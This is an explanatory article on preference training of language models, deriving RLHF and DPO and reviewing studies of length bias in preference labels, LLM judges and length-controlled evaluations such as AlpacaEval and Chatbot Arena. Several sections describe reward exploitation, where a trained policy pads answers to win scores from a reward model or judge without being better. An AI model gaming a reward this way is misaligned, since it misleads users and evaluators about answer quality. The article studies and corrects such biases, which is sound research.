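# Biases of preference-trained language models, and whether RL-free methods avoid them

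## How do human comparisons train a language model, with and without reinforcement learning?

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. These judgements can come from people or other language models. The standard method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns the judgements into a numerical score and then trains the model to write high-scoring answers. Since 2023, many developers have instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which learn from the judgements without reinforcement learning. Preference training makes models better at following instructions, but it also gives them habits that make answers more likely to be preferred without making them better. The best measured of these habits is writing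 more than the content needs.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models that score or compare answers favor a padded answer over a short one. The researchers built pairs of answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. For a question about the health effects of regular exercise, the short answer is ten words long: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The padded version takes 41 words to make the same points, with "muscular fortification through resistance training" in place of "strengthens muscles", though it is not pure filler, since it also mentions jogging and half an hour a day. Across all the pairs, the verbose version won 60.1% of the time. If padding adds nothing, a model unaffected by length should favor the verbose version about 50% of the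 time. The margin is modest, but preference training can turn a small bias in the judgements into a large one in the trained model.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. It works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

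The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training.

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the log-probability of those answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the experts' distribution over answers and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. SFT is therefore imitation, and a perfectly trained model would answer like whoever wrote the example answers.

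Writing a good demonstration takes more work than picking the better of two answers. In the next stage, the fine-tuned model typically writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge marks one as chosen ($y_w$, for "winning") and the other as rejected ($y_l$), forming a preference pair. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer recommends a polite explanation and supplies a draft. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The chosen answer is also more than twice as long. The dataset records only which answer won, so a model trained on it has to learn from many other pairs whether politeness, the draft or length made the difference.

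Learning from such labels requires some assumption about how quality produces choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer beats another is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward answer's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. The formula follows if the judge perceives each reward with random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks the answer that looks better. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

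The model also rules out preferences that run in circles. Zeng and colleagues construct three judges, each perfectly consistent, whose pooled votes favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. No reward function can reproduce these pooled preferences. Real datasets pool many judges, so the reward learned from them is at best a compromise.

The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises

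$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and the average runs over the preference pairs. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Any property of the text that helps to predict the winner will lower it, whether or not that property has anything to do with quality. This is where biases get in.

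### The reinforcement-learning objective and its optimum

RLHF next trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. The KL penalty exists because the reward model has learned from answers that resemble the reference model's, and its scores are much less trustworthy on answers unlike those (out of distribution). The penalty also preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that without it, the best policy would give the single top-scoring answer every time.

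Nobody can average over all possible answers, so training uses a sample of them. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, limits the size of each update and trains another network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

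The optimum that these algorithms approach has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. The KL penalty is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, so the objective for one prompt is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

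$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

in which $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy: the reference probability of each answer times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled.

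Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model. Under the optimal policy, the odds of the first against the second are $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Under Bradley–Terry, $\Delta r$ is the log of the odds that judges prefer the first. The optimal policy therefore raises the judges' odds, including any bias in them, to the power $1/\beta$.

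Suppose judges pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, when the optimal policy gives one of these two answers, it gives the longer one 55% of the time. This rises to 88% with $\beta = 0.1$, a value used in many experiments, and to 98% with $\beta = 0.05$. A slight preference in the data can therefore become a nearly fixed one in the policy, even when the reward model and the algorithm work correctly.

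### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

On its own this is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels:

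$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

What remains contains only probabilities of whole answers, which a language model can compute directly. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model:

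$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed set of pairs. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which researchers call the implicit reward, takes the place of the reward. It is positive when training has made an answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when less probable. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any Bradley–Terry reward up to a constant for each prompt, so in principle dropping the separate reward model does not reduce expressive power.

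Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which is close to one when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly and close to zero once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. In practice, a version without this weighting could produce degenerate text.

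In the first tests, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When asked only which summary was better, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers used a prompt that also asked about concision.

Much of DPO's appeal was that it keeps no reward model or critic in memory and generates no text during training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) reported in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models had been trained with DPO.

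### What "RL-free" covers

RL-free methods, also known as direct methods, train the policy on preference data with a classification-style loss instead of sampling answers and reinforcing the good ones. The best known is DPO, which minimises $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected answer. This loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, so if judges always choose the same answer in a pair, nothing in the loss stops training from widening the gap. Several of the variants are partly attempts to deal with this. The table draws on Raheja and Pochhi and, for SLiC-HF, on *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

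| Method | Feedback | Loss | Reference model in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | Yes |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | Pairs | $(z-1)^2$, which aims at a fixed gap | Yes |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) | Single answers with a "good" or "bad" label | Separate, asymmetric losses for good and bad answers | Yes |
| SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration) | Pairs | Penalty until the chosen answer's log-probability leads by a set margin, plus an SFT term | No |
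| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Pairs | SFT loss on the chosen answer, plus a term that contrasts the odds of the two answers | No |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | Pairs | Like DPO, but with log-probability per token and a target margin | No |

Whether a method uses reinforcement learning is separate from where its answers come from. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand, while online training uses answers that the current policy generates during training. PPO and GRPO are online. DPO was originally offline but can also run online. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model or an LLM judge (a language model that compares answers in place of a person) labels the better one in each pair, DPO trains on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats.

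Iterative DPO with a reward model uses no reinforcement learning, but a separate reward model guides every round. RRHF also uses a separate reward model without reinforcement learning. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the reward model ranks several candidate answers, and a ranking loss then trains the policy to match that order.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used the best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO in their dialogue experiments. So a method can be free of reinforcement learning and still favour answers that a reward model mistakenly scores too high. Whether "RL-free" training avoids a bias may therefore depend on which of these set-ups is meant.

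### Why DPO might escape reward exploitation, and why it might not

Reward exploitation happens when a policy produces answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not value. PPO creates many opportunities for this because the policy generates new answers throughout training, and a fixed reward model scores them. If the reward model overrates very long answers, the policy will eventually sample some, and the next update will make them more common.

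Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. It samples no answers during training and computes its loss only on answers that a judge has compared, so it was reasonable to hope that it would reduce over-optimisation. Park and colleagues wrote that over-optimisation was harder to define without an explicit reward model, and that it was unclear whether the problem carried over to DPO. The inventors of DPO had also noticed a slight drop in performance late in one of their training runs and wondered whether over-optimisation was the cause.

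The opposing argument is that DPO can learn the same biases because it uses the same data. In the 55% example, the reward model accurately learned a preference for length that was already in the judgements. DPO fits those judgements under the same Bradley–Terry assumption and, in theory, has the same optimum. If judges give longer answers a small bonus, the reward that best explains their choices includes that bonus, and a perfect DPO run would reproduce it, amplified by $1/\beta$ like any other reward difference. Avoiding sampling during training also protects less than it seems to, because the trained policy still writes its own answers, and some may be unlike anything in the preference data.

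In theory, RLHF and DPO should share any bias that comes from the labels. Offline DPO could in principle avoid the errors of a separately trained reward model, but it could also make errors of its own, because it is equivalent to RLHF only under ideal conditions. Zeng and colleagues show that when the comparison pairs don't cover every possible answer, the DPO loss has solutions that the RLHF objective excludes.

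### What counts as a bias

A bias here is a feature of an answer that raises its chance of winning a comparison without raising its quality. Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what the added content justifies. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, use a narrower definition, in which a judge fails when stylistic patterns sway it more than critical errors do. That requires one of the answers to be wrong. The broader definition also covers the exercise example, where both answers are correct and one is padded.

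Quality is hard to separate from length in this definition, because a longer answer is sometimes better for being longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test designed to separate them. The test used 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts, and 25 in which the shorter answer was a complete one cut to about 40% of its length. Three LLM judges all tended to prefer the expanded answers in the first set, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. They also chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so counting every win by a longer answer as bias would overstate the problem.

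Lengthening an answer without adding facts is also an imperfect test of length bias. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises the concern that the rewriting may also change the answer's fluency or style, so a judge who prefers the longer version may be responding to something other than length. Comparing answers that a model happened to write at different lengths avoids the rewriting but makes it hard to be sure that the answers are equally good.

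## Why do preference labels favour longer answers?

In most preference datasets, the chosen answers are slightly longer than the rejected ones. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found this pattern across 14 widely used datasets. Park and colleagues give average lengths for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), in which people picked the better of two replies in conversations with an AI assistant, and for Reddit TL;DR, in which people compared short summaries of Reddit posts.

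In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a newer dataset without human labellers. GPT-4o wrote difficult prompts and several answers to each, and a reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The relative length gap between the two is about the same as in the older data.

| Dataset | Labeller | Chosen (average) | Rejected (average) | Chosen longer by |
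|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | People | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | 5.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | 7.7% |
| PiKa | Reward model | 5,343 characters | 4,969 characters | 7.5% |

A gap of four tokens is very small compared with the variation in HH reply lengths, which have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, compared lengths within each pair and found that the chosen reply was 2.87 words longer on average, with most differences close to zero. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested simple rules, including one based on reply length, on 8,552 pairs that appear to be HH's test set, and the rules did only slightly better than chance. An earlier version of that work used only 500 pairs and found that the rejected replies were longer on average, so a sample of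 that size can get even the direction of the difference wrong.

In PiKa, the reward model ranked the longest of five answers first for 30.8% of prompts. Yin and colleagues argue from this that length did not dominate the labels either, but the figure would be about 20% if length were unrelated to the scores. PiKa's answers are also so long that 7.5% of their length is roughly 90 tokens, more than an average reply in HH.

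Preference labels can also favour shorter answers. In the automatically constructed training pairs of *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), the preferred answers were generally shorter for one model, Phi-3, and longer for another, Llama 3. The preference for shorter answers may arise because the work is about factual accuracy, and a short answer has fewer chances to include a false claim.

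Votes in side-by-side comparisons of different models can lean much further towards length. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people compared answers from ten models, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Some of that lean probably reflects real differences between the models, since models whose answers were typically longer still tended to rate higher after an adjustment for style. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) estimates that an answer about 2.7 times as long (one log unit) wins 13.9 percentage points more often, which works out to about 10 points for a doubling of length.

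### What people may see in a longer answer

The simplest explanation is that longer answers contain more of what people want. Explanations with supporting evidence tend to be longer than vague ones, and some users explicitly ask for long answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length bias but leaves open whether human preferences are entirely independent of length.

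The most detailed evidence on human raters comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants sent each opening prompt to as many as four models and rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured twelve features of the 29,347 answers and found that length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, after adjustment for the model, the position on the screen and the other eleven features. Relevance to the prompt was second, at 3.69 points. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the figure for length fell to 1.84 points, still higher than relevance at 1.12.

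Participants' comments also suggest that many of them knew they wanted longer or more detailed answers. At least 24% asked for one at some point, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Both figures are probably underestimates, because the rules used to detect these requests missed most of them. People who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their other conversations, so the requests reflect a real difference in taste. But a reward model that pools everyone's ratings will reward length about equally for all users.

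The 24% is limited evidence about much longer answers, because the median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long. Someone who wants more than 57 words may not want 600.

Another explanation is that raters use length as a stand-in for qualities they cannot easily check. A person who doesn't know whether an answer is correct may assume that a longer one took more care. PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Perceived factuality had almost no association with the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, a crude measure of factual density. This could mean that length itself impresses people, or that they respond to the total number of facts, which can be higher in a longer answer at the same density.

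The impression that longer answers are better seems to be wrong in one medical study, at least where safety is concerned. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with scores on a detailed rubric. The winning answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with scores on the safety-critical parts of the rubric.

The idea that people reward visible effort has less support. If they did, they might prefer answers that take longer to appear. *Worth the Wait?* compared answers that appeared on the screen at different speeds and found no such preference. An answer one log unit slower for its length won 0.2 points more often. When the analysis used only slowness caused by congestion at the provider, which should be unrelated to answer quality, the estimate was −2.9 points. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. Slower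 answers also drew slightly fewer thumbs-up. These results don't rule out that people take the length of a text as a sign of care.

### Do machine labellers have a stronger taste for length?

Much preference data now comes from language models or reward models, as in PiKa. The evidence is mixed on whether these labellers are more biased towards length than people are.

In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. But *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large comparison of human and machine evaluators across several languages, found that both slightly favoured longer answers, and that the preference was slightly stronger in people.

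Machine judges also differ a lot in how often they prefer the longer answer. *REPA* (2025) tested several on pairs of Russian answers. GigaChat Lite picked the longer answer in up to 56.8% of cases, depending on the criterion, while GigaChat Max, a larger model from the same family, stayed below 40%. Two machine-labelled datasets can therefore favour length to quite different degrees just because their builders used different judges.

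The instructions matter as well. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examined preference pairs meant to reflect the tastes of different personas. The chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths on average, but the labels for an "AI professor" strongly favoured longer answers. The paper suggests that this came from the labelling model's stereotype of professors as people who want every detail.

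### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues tried to explain why length helps an answer to win. They assume that the quality an annotator sees in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto D(y \mid x) + H(y \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the chance that the annotator finds the answer acceptable. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and non-toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. The researchers estimate $H$ with conditional entropy, which is higher when a text is more varied and less predictable.

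To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark under various instructions. GPT-4 also judged each new answer against its ordinary one, so a 50% win rate means that the instruction made no difference.

The first experiments varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers with broad, unrelated details also lost, as did biased, illogical and toxic ones. The next experiments varied information mass without deliberately changing desirability. Concise answers won 16.0% of the time, while detailed answers won 65.8%.

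In a further test, GPT-4 wrote answers within set word limits, again competing against its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length (words) | Information mass (entropy) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Up to about 700 words, the win rate and the entropy rise together as answers get longer, but both rise more and more slowly. We would expect this if judges reward information and each extra word adds less of it.

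If this account is right, a good part of the length effect is a preference for content rather than for length itself. That preference can still be unjustified, because an unneeded detail adds to entropy just as one that answers the question does. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

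The copy-and-paste result is also weaker than it looks, because it is easy to see that a text repeats itself three times. The padding in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* was much less obvious, and the padded answers won 60% of the time, so judges may penalise only the padding they notice.

The theory is also hard to test. The 913-word answers had the most information mass but did worse than the 708-word ones. Hu and colleagues say that very long answers can lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent. That is plausible, but they didn't measure desirability separately here, so one can attribute any win by a long answer to information and any loss to desirability.

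### How much of the effect is spurious?

Human votes from the same study allow a rough estimate. Twenty-five experts in language models compared GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with its ordinary ones, and with reference answers from the same 200-word range.

| GPT-4's answer | Human win rate against ordinary answers | Human win rate against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
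| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

In both rows, matching the length removes a little under half of the preference, measured as distance from 50%. That part includes the effect of useful information as well as padding and false impressions, because a longer answer has room for all of them. The spurious part is therefore probably less than half of the preference, at least for these prompts and this model. This is only a rough guide, since answers in the same 200-word range can still differ quite a lot in length.

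In this experiment, people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers almost equally. Detailed answers had a higher win rate against ordinary answers than concise ones did, by 51 percentage points when people judged and 50 when GPT-4 judged.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the other features of the answer are known. If longer answers in a dataset always contain more useful facts, collecting more labels like these would not show whether length is spurious, because a reward for facts and a reward for length could explain every label equally well. To tell the two rewards apart, researchers have to vary length and content separately or use an independent measure of quality.

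Length bias is easier to test in school mathematics, because a solution can become longer and stay correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares a concise correct solution, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one to the same problem. The concise solutions average 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. A reward model passes if verbosity alone never makes it prefer an incorrect solution. This standard is sensible because it doesn't require the reward model to ignore length in every case, but it is hard to apply to questions that have no single correct answer.

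### From a preference for length to a reward per token

Suppose that an answer 10 tokens longer wins 55% of the time, and that length is the only feature the reward model can use. If every token adds the same reward $a$, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$10a = \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20, \qquad a \approx 0.02$$

A lead of 100 tokens is then worth a reward of about 2, and the predicted win rate is

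$$P(\text{longer answer wins}) = \sigma(100 \times 0.02) = \sigma(2) \approx 88\%$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by $e^{20}$, or about 500 million.

But no judge in this example compared answers 100 tokens apart. The 88% comes from assuming that the hundredth extra token is worth as much as the first, and other assumptions fit the data just as well. Suppose the judges compared answers of 100 and 110 tokens. If reward depends on the logarithm of length, a 200-token answer beats a 100-token answer 81% of the time, but a 1,100-token answer beats a 1,000-token answer only 55% of the time. If judges slightly prefer the longer answer but don't care how much longer it is, the longer answer wins 55% of the time whatever the gap. The prediction therefore depends on how the reward model generalises beyond the labelled comparisons.

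The reward of 0.02 per token is also not an estimate for any real dataset. If the two replies in every HH pair differed by exactly 50 tokens, that reward would make the longer reply win 73% of the time, and chosen replies would be 23 tokens longer than rejected ones on average. The real average gap in HH is 3.9 tokens. Under the same assumption, the longer reply would win only 54% of the time, which implies a reward of about 0.003 per token.

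If the replies instead differed by only 5 tokens, the longer one would have to win 89% of the time to produce the same average gap. So a small average gap does not by itself show that the labellers had a weak preference for longer replies, because the two replies may have been similar in length.

A constant reward per token fits poorly in studies that compare answers with larger differences in length. In *PARIKSHA*, machine judges preferred the longer answer about 60% of the time across differences of 40 to 100 words. With a constant reward per word, a 60% win rate at 40 words would have risen to 73% at 100. Beyond 100 words, the preference weakened. *PARIKSHA* suggests that some of the longest answers may have contained gibberish, because the models were weak in some of the languages.

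The word-limit experiment by Hu and colleagues gives a similar result for GPT-4 as judge. Under a Bradley–Terry model, reward rises by about 0.59 per 100 words between 146 and 355 words, then by 0.33 and 0.23 per 100 words over the next two steps, and falls by 0.10 per 100 words over the last. Extrapolating reward linearly from the two shortest lengths would predict a 96% win rate for the 913-word answers, but they won 67% of the time.

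## How can an evaluation separate length from quality?

Developers often compare chat models by win rate, usually with an LLM judge because human comparisons are too expensive to repeat after every training run. If that judge favours longer answers, a training method can raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gave an early warning that win rates can rise with answer length. It used GPT-4 to compare answers from 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models, fine-tuned on different instruction datasets, with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the answers. The model trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of the time and the one trained on Flan V2 only 3.2%, although the Flan V2 model did slightly better on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge.

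Averages for whole models can't show whether GPT-4 favored length itself or the usefulness of the longer answers. But GPT-4 preferred a 7B model to a 65B model trained only on human-written data, even though human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

### Length-controlled win rates

On AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

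$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh(\Delta\ell/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the length term, $\Delta\ell$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi_m$ measures how much extra length helps this model. Because tanh flattens out, when an answer is already much longer than the baseline's, adding more length helps it little. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others.

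The length-controlled win rate is the regression's average prediction with the length term set to zero. Suppose that the model term is −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 0.8 and the prompt term is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then has a predicted 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

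| Model | Raw win rate (concise / standard / detailed) | Length-controlled win rate (concise / standard / detailed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3% | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6% | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4% | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3% |

The correction removed almost all the variation for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1's controlled win rate still varied by 12 points, down from 15. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

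Correcting AlpacaEval scores for length also raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is only modest evidence that the correction isolates quality, because Arena's voters also favour longer answers and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). It does suggest that the raw AlpacaEval score gave length more weight than those voters did.

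Controlling for length can change a win rate substantially. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a policy trained with a standard reward model had a raw win rate of 29.4% against GPT-4 Turbo but a length-controlled win rate of 13.2%.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to human votes, which a Bradley–Terry regression turns into a score for each model. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to that regression:

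$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(q_A - q_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the models' scores, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $c_k$ measures the effect of each style feature $z_k$. The features other than length count headers, bold text and lists. Dividing by the combined length of the two answers makes a 20-token difference matter more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens ($|z| = 0.33$) than between answers of 500 and 520 ($|z| = 0.02$).

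Ranking models by $q$ alone moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, whereas Arena estimates a single effect for all models. Arena can therefore use other models' answers to correct the score of a model that is nearly always verbose, but this correction assumes that voters respond to length the same way regardless of which model wrote the answer.

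### Comparing answers of similar length

An evaluation can match answers by length before comparing them, instead of correcting for length afterwards. The human votes on answers of similar length came from AdapAlpaca, a test that does this by having GPT-4 write a reference answer for each 200-word range. Hu and colleagues also used it to check how much of DPO's improvement came from length. They tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which made the models' answers roughly 40% longer.

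| Model size | Gain in win rate on AlpacaEval | Gain at matched length |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the gain remained, so DPO seems to have done more than lengthen the answers. The comparison isn't exact, because longer answers are judged against different references, and a reference written to a word limit may be better or worse than GPT-4's ordinary answer.

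Park and colleagues compared training runs with the same average answer length. DPO with a length penalty and a low β produced answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with a high β, but improved the win rate by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR, a difference that average length can't explain.

A third approach is to put a word limit in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) set the limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models and used that answer as the opponent. Any answer over the limit lost automatically, so no model could win by writing more than its opponent. However, a model's win rate then depends heavily on how often it follows the limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%.

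### Where length control goes wrong

The same work also showed that a model's length-controlled win rate still depends on how long its answers are. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow word limits and then changed only the limit in the prompt, its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%. Ordinary DPO training had made a smaller difference, raising the original model's rate from 22.9% to 26.3%. Some of the variation across word limits may reflect real differences in quality, since a very tight limit can make an answer worse. But a developer could still gain several points by finding the length that scores best.

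A more basic problem is that when a model's longer answers win because they contain a useful explanation, the regression may attribute those wins to length and remove them from the score. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Their analysis can't rule this out, because they observed the lengths rather than assigning them at random.

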